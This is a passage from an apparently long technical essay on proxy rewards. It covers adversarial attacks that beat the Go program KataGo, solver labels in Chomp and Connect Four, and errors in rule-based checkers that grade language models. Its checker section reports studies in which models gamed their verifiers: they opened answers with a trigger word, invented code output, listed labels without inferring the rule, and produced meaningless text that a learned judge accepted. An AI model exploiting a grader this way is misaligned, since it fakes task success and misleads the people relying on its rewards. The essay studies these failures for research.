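If KataGo's liberty, ladder or pass-alive features caused the failure, programs without them should judge rings better. Wu entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and reported that all three "very massively misevaluate" them, just as KataGo does. These programs are independent replications of AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone, so they should lack KataGo's special features and its ownership and score targets. However, Leela Zero used some data generated with early ELF networks, so those two are not fully independent of each other.

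The original adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF, according to figures quoted in the discussion. But it had trained only against KataGo, and during its search it predicted the other programs' moves with KataGo's network, so these low rates don't show that KataGo's hand-made parts made it more vulnerable. Wu also points out that programs differ in style, so some may form rings less readily. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, and Tseng and colleagues list Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as other programs that lose to the attack.

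Tseng and colleagues tested another possible cause, the convolutional network. They trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, a network in which any point can draw on information from any other in a single layer. Training took 563 days of computing on one graphics processor, and the program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer*, which presents the games, reports that the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits with no further training. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards.

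The transformer is weaker evidence about hand-made features than it seems. Tseng and colleagues changed the network's architecture but followed a training recipe similar to KataGo's, so the program presumably kept KataGo's features and auxiliary targets. They did leave out one hand-made part, a set of opening positions that KataGo's developers had constructed to correct a known weakness in a complicated corner pattern. The transformer misplayed that pattern and lost a game to a professional.

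| Network | KataGo's features and extra targets | Programs | Misjudges rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Yes | KataGo | Yes |
| Convolutional | Apparently not | Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, MiniGo | Yes |
| Transformer | Presumably | Tseng and colleagues' program | Yes |
| Transformer | No | None published | Unknown |

So neither the hand-made features nor a convolutional network is necessary for the failure. The features could still make KataGo somewhat better or worse on rings. We can't tell from this comparison, because these programs also differ in size, training data and search. We could measure the features' effect by retraining KataGo without them and testing it on rings.

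There is little reason to expect that the hand-made features mislead the network here. A program can count a group's liberties exactly whatever its shape, so KataGo's code should correctly mark a ring that is down to three liberties, but it marks no group with more than three. The ring in the 16-stone example has four liberties and gets no mark, so the network has to estimate how safe it is. The ring may already be lost by the time it is marked, so the three-liberty limit may be too low to help. Exact counts for larger groups might prevent the failure, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

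Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, and suspect self-play, in which a program's only opponent has the same strength and blind spots. They also leave open that a much deeper transformer might cope. Their result is evidence that the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks. Wu had left that question open in 2023, when he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

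His explanation also doesn't depend entirely on convolution. Programmers often make a similar mistake when they write code to walk through a network of connected points and forget to record which ones it has visited. The code works on trees but goes wrong on rings. Keeping that record takes extra memory, so a transformer might also learn the simpler method if rings are rare. Tseng and colleagues mention other work in which a hybrid of the two architectures was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable to some rings.

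### Adding the missing positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding rings to its training, without changing the reward or the labels. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players found other examples. Within two months, Wu reported that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically for many rings, though some cases improved more slowly.

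The retrained KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, adapted the adversary to the new versions and beat them again. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence with nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

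| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift (not cyclic) | 512 | 91% |
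| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |

Training on rings helped in some ways. No attack on a retrained version matched the original attack's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and the separately trained adversary's win rate against the nine-round version fell sharply when KataGo searched more. KataGo also learned to beat each particular adversary with relatively little computation. In the nine-round series, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation on attack as on defence.

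But KataGo did not learn a general rule about rings. The new attacks varied the size and position of the ring, or the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can defend against one version can defend against the others, but the network had to learn many of them separately. The last adversary in the series needed about a quarter as much training computation as its victim, and the separately trained one needed less than 5%.

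These results fit an error that began with too few examples. KataGo could learn to judge the practised rings correctly with the same reward, kinds of label and features, so those signals can't have been wrong on every ring. But the shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the error, because a beginner needs only a few examples to generalize from one ring to another, while the learning method needs far more.

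The hand-written starting positions also have their own design distribution, which is the rings that players and researchers had already found. An adversary can search for others. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or finding a method that generalizes better from a small one.

### Passing too early

Before finding the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues found the pass attack, which gets KataGo to pass too soon. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

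Critics of this attack objected that people would remove the stray enemy stones in KataGo's territory as dead, so the loss is weak evidence about KataGo's skill. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under the scoring rule used in the match. Both arguments seem right. The pass was a real mistake under that rule, because KataGo could have captured the stones first, but it was not a mistake about which stones could survive.

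A hand-made signal is a more plausible cause of the fatal pass than of the cyclic attack's success. Wu's 2019 description of KataGo includes a tiny bonus for passing when playing on would lead to the same score. If the network wrongly predicted equal scores, that bonus would push it towards the fatal pass. Running the attack on a network trained without the bonus would test this, but nobody appears to have done so.

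Wang and colleagues stopped the pass attack completely by forbidding KataGo to pass until all its legal moves lay inside its own pass-alive territory. The change hardly affected KataGo's strength. The restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move. When Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the restricted version, they found the cyclic attack.

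In the cyclic attack, the adversary captures KataGo's ring and takes its stones off the board. KataGo loses those stones whichever way the players count, so this attack raises no comparable dispute about scoring.

### Giving stones away

Tseng and colleagues' gift attack also involves a rule that limits repetition. Most versions of Go forbid players from recreating an earlier position, so that games can't go on forever. Under positional superko, a move is illegal if it recreates any earlier arrangement of stones. Under situational superko, it is illegal only if the player next to move would also be the same as before.

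In the gift attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one back, but positional superko forbids this because the recapture would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary then has time to make a second eye, which saves a group that should have died. The exchange would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

Wu's best guess is that the network generalized too far from harmless cases. Similar shapes appear fairly often in normal games, where giving away the two stones does no harm and the superko rule almost never affects the best move. When he changed the superko rule in the attacked positions, the network's predictions did not change. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule even in these positions, where the rule decides the result.

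KataGo has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but only for the current turn. When KataGo offers the stones, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so it isn't marked yet. As with the liberty marks, the hand-made feature is accurate but comes too late, and the network has to learn the rest from rare examples.

This mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged cyclic group. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched much more. Pelrine reproduced the attack when KataGo had a single visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo did not make the mistake.

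### Exact labels in Chomp and Connect Four

The Go results leave open whether auxiliary targets tend to help or harm play in rare positions. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) studied this question in Connect Four and Chomp, which are simple enough for a solver to find the best move exactly. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it and every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top-left corner loses.

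A number can record whether a Chomp position is winning. The solver gives each position *s* its Grundy number,

g(s) = the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that no position reachable in one move has.

If only the poisoned square is left, the player to move has no safe move, so *g* = 0 and that player loses. With one more square beside it, the player can take that square and leave *g* = 0, so this position has *g* = 1 and is winning. In general, the best moves from a winning position are those that leave the opponent with *g* = 0.

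Kong and colleagues first trained programs in the standard AlphaZero way, with no extra targets. In the games examined on square Chomp boards, the programs found a correct move whenever one existed. This may be because square boards have an easy strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. Rectangular boards lack this symmetry, and the programs usually got the first move wrong on them.

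Kong and colleagues then added an auxiliary loss based on the solver. The total loss became

L = L_policy + L_value + λ · L_aux, with L_aux = −Σₐ q(a) log p(a),

where *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for move *a*, *q* puts nearly all its weight on the solver's best moves, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. The search and the other labels stayed the same. Each program played 60 full games against itself, spread over three training runs, and also chose moves in randomly generated positions.

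| Game | Labels | Full games without a mistake | Moves matching the solver | Random positions matching the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
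| Connect Four | With solver | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

The program trained on the solver's labels played perfect full games on one Chomp board, but it missed the best move in six of the 35 random positions on that board. Kong and colleagues suggest that training on perfect games may leave a program weak in positions that such games never reach, much as KataGo is weak on rings that its self-play seldom produces. In Connect Four, the labels delayed the first mistake from about the second move to about the sixth, but the program still made at least one mistake in every game.

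Extra labels can therefore improve play when they are exact and directly relevant. KataGo's ownership and score targets could still be a cause of its mistakes with cyclic groups, because they describe how a game ended and never identify the best move. KataGo's developers couldn't use the same method, since no solver can handle full-sized Go. Giving the Chomp networks the three latest positions instead of one changed the input rather than the labels, and it didn't help on either rectangular board.

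The standard programs also show that self-play can produce wrong labels without any hand-made rule. The value label is the result of the finished game, so a losing position is labelled a win if the opponent fails to take advantage. This happened in 3.1% of the positions that the solver rated as lost on the smaller Chomp board, 4.3% on the larger one and 14.4% in Connect Four. Adding the solver's labels to training did not reliably reduce these errors, and on the smaller Chomp board the rate rose to 14.0%.

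The same thing could happen with rings in Go. If both copies of KataGo rate a vulnerable ring as safe, neither is likely to attack or defend it, and the ring may survive to the end of the game. The ownership label then marks its stones as alive, and the player who should have lost them may win. Training on this label reinforces the misjudgment, even though the scoring rule is correct and the label accurately records how the game ended.

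## Rule-based checkers that grade language models

The programs that grade a language model's answers sometimes mark a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct, and the model trains on those marks. They are less reliable than the exact rule that decides who won when KataGo finishes a game.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same question, a rule-based verifier marks each one 1 or 0, and training makes the answers marked 1 more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in these marks and report that most open reasoning models are now trained this way. The marks are cheap and need no human labour, and many researchers assumed they would be hard for a model to exploit.

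A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer with the others written for the same question. If the *n* answers receive marks *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, the advantage of answer *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the marks) / (standard deviation of the marks).

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If all the answers to a question get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

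### What the two main checkers assume

The usual checker for mathematics is an answer matcher, which extracts the final answer, standardizes the notation, and compares the result with an answer key. The simplest matchers compare character strings, and better ones also compare numbers or algebraic expressions. The design assumption is that an answer is correct exactly when these rules can match it to the key.

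For code, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on a few chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The designer assumes that a program that is correct on the tested inputs will be correct on all the others. But if the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (1, 2), (3, 5) and (0, 4), a program that always returns the second number passes all three tests.

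A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi find that answer matchers mostly make false negatives and unit tests mostly make false positives, though both patterns have exceptions.

### Correct answers that matchers reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three popular matchers accept correct answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, had language models answer them, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer agreed with the key. To test those judgments, two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, including some from a fifth dataset on general science, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The table gives the percentage of a strong open reasoning model's correct answers that the matchers accepted.

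| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| DeepscaleR | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| ORZ-Math | 89 | 94 | 95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78 | 86 | 88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35 | 58 | 47 |

The Verl matcher mainly compares strings, and averages 86% on the four mathematics datasets. The other two can interpret mathematical notation and average 92% and 93%. When any of the three accepted an answer, it was correct at least 98% of the time. They missed some correct answers because their rules didn't cover enough ways of writing the same thing. For example, one matcher rejected an angle of 45° because the key gave π/4.

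The Hugging Face matcher also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated to write. A matcher that works well on one model may therefore do worse on a stronger one.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided needing a judge by rewriting answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is an error. Four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for real training runs. But many of the failures have trivial causes that a programmer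 could fix.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 model answers that a matcher called Prime Verifier had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models both judged it so, and a manual check of 200 of the answers counted as correct found one mistake. The 38.5% figure is widely cited and easy to misread as the share of correct answers that the matcher rejected.

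The share of correct answers that a matcher rejects can differ a lot from the share of rejected answers that are correct. Suppose a matcher rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, the matcher rejects 80 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so 29% of the rejected answers are correct. If a better model gets 950 right, the same matcher rejects 95 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so 66% of the rejected answers are correct.

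### How a false negative affects training

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a rule-based checker rejected a correct answer. The problem was to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal to the 448/15625 in the answer key.

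Suppose the model writes eight answers to this question. Four give the fraction and get a mark of 1. Three are wrong and get 0, and the last gives the correct decimal but also gets 0. The mean and standard deviation of the marks are both 0.5, so each accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each rejected answer, including the correct decimal, has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

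Suppose that these eight answers are the only ones the model can give, and that each starts with a probability of 12.5%. A small training step might multiply each probability by e^(0.1·A) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Each accepted answer rises to 13.7%, and each rejected one, including the correct decimal, falls to 11.3%. With correct marking, the mean would have been 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484, so the decimal would have had an advantage of +0.77 and become more likely.

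This doesn't necessarily make the model worse at probability. The accepted answers may contain the same reasoning followed by a fraction, in which case the model can just learn to write fractions. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, saw something similar when they trained models on arithmetic with a checker they had deliberately corrupted to reject correct answers in a common format. The models first learned to avoid the format, then improved at arithmetic and ended up about as good as models trained with a perfect checker.

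False negatives do more damage when the checker rejects every correct answer to a question, because all the marks are then 0 and the model learns nothing from it. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for about 50% of the questions, while the language models that rechecked the answers found none for 35%. The questions lost this way were hard, and a rare success on a hard question is especially useful. If one answer in eight is correct and the checker recognises it, that answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65.

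Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. With this second check, average scores on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the improvement came from their own benchmark of 250 questions with hard-to-check answers, where the first model's score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the three standard benchmarks, the changes ranged from about −1 to +5 points. False negatives had already occurred on the training questions, so the gain from training on an ordinary set of questions would probably be smaller.

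### Wrong answers that checkers accept

If a checker's errors were random, a low error rate would be fairly reassuring. Let *f*⁺ be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer and *f*⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − *f*⁻ on average and a wrong one earns *f*⁺, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻.

With 1% false positives and 14% false negatives, *J* (1 minus the two error rates) is 0.85. Training still favors correct answers, but slightly less strongly, so the model learns more slowly. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct marking. But they also report that another model collapsed when only 30% of the marks were reversed.

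A rule makes the same mistake on every case of the same kind, and a model can learn to produce such cases. One of the matchers that Xin tested treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. This is sensible for rounded decimals, but it also means that 10,001 is accepted when the correct answer is 10,000. The matcher rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. Anyone could have predicted this threshold from the tolerance in the code, but a test on schoolbook answers, which are usually small, could easily have missed it.

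Xin did no training, but Egashira and colleagues trained models with a similar rule, under which the checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly all of the models' wrong answers. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the models had little to learn from and stopped improving well below the level they reached with a perfect checker.

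In other runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under correct marking. The model had learned to begin with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model wrote code and then invented the code's output. Very few answers contained "python" at the start of training, so the checker's initial error rate did not predict this drop. These errors were planted and unusually easy to trigger, so the results show how a systematic false positive can affect training but not how often this happens.

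### Programs that pass weak tests

The number of unit tests matters a great deal. If a faulty program fails on 1% of possible inputs, three tests chosen at random will all miss the fault 97% of the time, and 105 tests will all miss it 35% of the time. Real test writers don't choose inputs at random, and good ones try the cases most likely to cause trouble. But a fault in a case the writer never thought of can go undetected no matter how many other cases they test.

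These numbers roughly match the results of an experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Each programming task in the MBPP dataset has about three tests, and an extended version adds about 105 more. Zhang trained the same small model on 250 of these tasks with either the original tests or only the additional tests as the reward, using five random seeds for each. The original tests inflated the training reward by about 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the additional tests, and according to Zhang's analysis, a difference of more than 0.75 points is unlikely.

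The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the additional ones. Zhang inspected them all and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, so failing the additional tests did not prove that a program was faulty either. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the model had written the same kinds of faulty program before training. It apparently earned some undeserved reward without learning to seek it. The models in the study were small and trained for only 400 steps, so a stronger model or a longer run could behave differently.

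Models did learn to exploit a different rule-based checker. In a study by Helff and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether their answer gave each example the right label. This test works only if a model can't get the labels right without finding the rule. Trained models instead listed the labels one by one, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The loophole worked on every task and was easy to find, whereas the faulty programs in Zhang's experiment were wrong in many different ways and shared no trick that a model could learn.

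### Why training records don't reveal false positives

Average reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a checker never rejects a correct answer. At first it accepts 50% of a model's answers, and 10% of those are wrong, so the model is correct 45% of the time. If training raises the acceptance rate to 70% but 40% of the accepted answers are now wrong, the model is correct only 42% of the time.

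Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no analysis of the training records alone can reliably detect whether a checker has accepted wrong answers. Their argument compares two cases with the same checker and the same model, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the checker's marks, so it produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both cases, and the records are identical. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on these records can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking correct ones.

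The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and it rules out guarantees but not good guesses. An engineer who reads the answers, or knows that the tests never include negative numbers, has information that the marks do not contain. Researchers also try to forecast when exploitation of a checker will dominate a training run, but they need information of this kind to confirm that it has.

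### Faulty tests in benchmarks

Benchmarks use the same kinds of checker to measure models, so checker errors distort published scores. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a real bug or other issue in an open-source program, and unit tests check the fix. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in 2026, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the remaining problems, since flawed tests are one reason models often fail a problem. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, and found faults in about 30% of its 731 tasks.

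The same tests can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan in which an automated attacker, allowed several attempts, found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. An ordinary model may seldom write such a fix, even on tasks where one exists.

These audits show that careful people can write tests for real software and still get many of them wrong, so that the tests accept incorrect code or reject correct code. All the audits concern benchmark tests, and they don't show that any developer used those tests as training rewards or that a model learned to exploit them.

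### Replacing the checker with a learned judge

The usual repair is to have a language model compare the answer with the key. It can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without anyone writing a rule for it. On 500 mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues counted these errors:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 52 | 0 |
| Language model | 81 | 168 |

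That judge was worse in both respects, though other judges do better. Not all of them lean towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi mention one learned model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

A common compromise, used by TinyV, is to apply the rules first and send the judge only the answers they reject. The judge can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance, so the combination never has more false negatives than the rules alone, and never fewer false positives. Huang and colleagues tested two such combinations on the DeepscaleR dataset, one with a general-purpose judge and one with the same judge after extra training in marking answers. The middle columns below show errors per 1,000 correct answers, converted from their accuracy figures. The last column shows the best average score on six benchmarks for a model trained with each checker.

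| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 65 | 5 | 55.0% |
| Rules, then general-purpose judge | 32 | 14 | 57.3% |
| Rules, then specially trained judge | 27 | 17 | 55.6% |

The general-purpose judge halved the false negatives but added nine false positives, which was a worthwhile trade. On a fixed set of answers, the specially trained judge looked about as good. But after roughly 450 rounds of training with this judge, the model began producing certain meaningless outputs that the judge accepted. The reward rose sharply, while accuracy as measured by GPT-4o fell steeply. On another dataset, the model trained with this judge scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the model trained with rules alone.

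Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of misleading answer on a range of judges. Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict were the easiest to fool, and one of them accepted one kind of misleading answer 77.9% of the time. Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but those specialised in mathematics were vulnerable even when large. The general-purpose judge from the table was also easy to fool, but the model trained with it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to discover the judge's weaknesses. If so, a stronger model might discover them.

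These tricks almost never worked on judges that give a verdict without writing any reasoning. In a training run with one such judge, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. This is promising, but it comes from a single run, and GPT-4o is also a learned judge that could share some of the same weaknesses.

Engineers can also retrain a judge on the tricks that have fooled it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, retraining cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that had occurred without it. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Similarly, new adversaries beat KataGo after it had learned to handle the rings it was shown.

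## Predicting failures from how a proxy was built

Retraining a judge on the tricks that fooled it fixes failures that have already happened. Engineers would rather know about failures before training, and with a hand-designed proxy they can at least read the rule. But predicting a failure can mean predicting whether one exists, which cases trigger it, whether training will reach those cases, or when it will reach them.

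For the blocked on-ramp, the reward rule and the road layout are enough to answer the first two questions. The answers to the other two also depend on the learner, because only the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' experiments blocked the ramp.

| Method | Does a failure exist? | Which cases? | Will training reach them? | When? | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule for its assumptions | Yes | Yes | No | No | The rule, and someone who knows the task well |
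| Listing what the rule leaves out | Under some conditions | Names the quantities at risk | Assumes so | No | A list of what people value and how those things compete |
| Checking a reward on sample outcomes | Yes | Only those compared | No | No | The full reward and people's ranking of the outcomes |
| Measuring distance to another reward | Limits the harm | No | No | No | A reference reward |
| Searching for bad cases | Yes, if it finds one | Yes | Seldom | No | A system to query and a way to recognise mistakes |
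| Simulating training | No | No | Yes | Yes | A known loophole, a detector for it and some small training runs |

### Reading the rule for its assumptions

The most direct way to predict a failure is to write down each design assumption, build a case that violates it, and compare the proxy's score on that case with the score the designers would want. The next table does this for signals described earlier and shows whether anyone foresaw the failure.

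| Signal | Design assumption | Case that violates it | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-move pruning | Some legal move is at least as good as passing | Zugzwang | Yes. Programmers switch the shortcut off when few pieces remain |
| Reward for riding towards a goal | The rider keeps the ground already gained | Riding in circles | No, although adding up the reward over one lap would have shown it |
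| Answer matcher's notation rules | The rules cover every way of writing a correct answer | 45° when the key gives π/4 | Partly. Some matchers interpret notation, but testing exposed the remaining gaps |
| Answer matcher's tolerance of 0.01% | A number this close is the right answer, rounded | 10,001 when the answer is 10,000 | Apparently not, although the threshold follows from the code |
| KataGo's liberty marks | The network can judge groups with more than three liberties by itself | A large ring with four liberties | No, and nobody has shown that the marks are to blame |
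| KataGo's superko mark | Marking the moves forbidden this turn is enough | A gift of two stones that makes a later recapture illegal | No. An adversary found it |
| KataGo's bonus for passing | The network correctly predicts when playing on won't change the score | Stray enemy stones inside KataGo's area | No, and the bonus's role is untested |

Zugzwang is the only one of these failures that programmers clearly foresaw. Chess players already had a name for it and knew in which endings to expect it, so anyone who wrote down the assumption behind null-move pruning would have thought of the exception. Reading a rule to predict its failures works best in fields like chess, where people have already catalogued the exceptions.

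Theory can also help designers predict failures that people could once explain only afterwards. Randløv and Alstrøm discovered the circling only when they trained their bicycle-riding agent, but the potential-based theorem, published a year later, lets a designer check for such loops before training.

The KataGo rows differ because the marks are accurate. The doubtful assumption is about what the network will learn from the rest of its input, which nobody can check by reading the code that computes the marks. Programs that apparently lack these marks also misjudge large rings. Someone who had studied KataGo's hand-made features closely in 2019 would probably not have predicted the cyclic attack, and even if they had, they might have blamed the wrong part.

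The table also relies on hindsight. Once a failure is known, it is easy to name the assumption that caused it, but KataGo's code rests on dozens of similar assumptions, and most of them may never cause a loss. The table's seven rows were also hand-picked, so they can't give a success rate. To test the method fairly, designers would have to write down their predictions before training, then count both the failures they missed and the false alarms.

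### Listing what the rule leaves out

Sometimes a designer can't think of an exceptional case but does know that the proxy leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*) work out when this is enough to predict harm. They describe the world by attributes that people value, *s*₁ to *s*_L. True utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and rises with every attribute. This constraint represents limited resources, so when C(*s*) = 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible value *b*ᵢ. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes but omits at least one.

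Under these conditions, if optimising the proxy leads to a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the system could use to raise an attribute the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

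| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below its starting value. The early gain is no accident. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it,

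(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which in this example is 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy counts the two attributes that most need improving. They prove that a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes raises true utility at first, as long as the system doesn't waste resources. In the example, the gains stop when all four attributes reach 5, because their sensitivities are then equal, at 0.1. A designer who knew these functions could therefore predict the turning point, but would then also know the true utility and have much less need of a proxy.

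The final loss can be small even when an omitted attribute reaches its minimum, as in the example. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for every level of utility *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimising any such proxy then brings true utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is.

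The compactness condition fails if attributes can replace each other at a constant rate. Suppose utility is *x* + *y*, the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 10, and the proxy is *x*. Moving resources from *y* to *x* leaves utility at 10 no matter how far *y* falls. The condition typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, because trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become harmful.

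One objection to the model is that it lets the system trade any attribute for any other. Real systems choose actions, and one action usually changes many attributes together. A recommender that promotes better conversations may improve both engagement and well-being, and may have no easy way to raise one without the other. Many things people value are correlated in this way across the situations that are easy to reach. The model also assumes that attributes compete, although some real improvements to one attribute don't reduce any other.

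This objection weakens the prediction but doesn't remove the danger. A more capable system may separate attributes that a weaker one can't, so a proxy that is accurate enough for the weaker system could fail with the stronger one. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks lowered the true reward when the pandemic proxy left out political cost, but raised it when a Riverraid proxy left out the game score. A designer can therefore use a list of omitted attributes to decide what to monitor, but predicting a loss also requires evidence that the system can lower those attributes separately from the ones the proxy includes.

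### Checking a reward on sample outcomes

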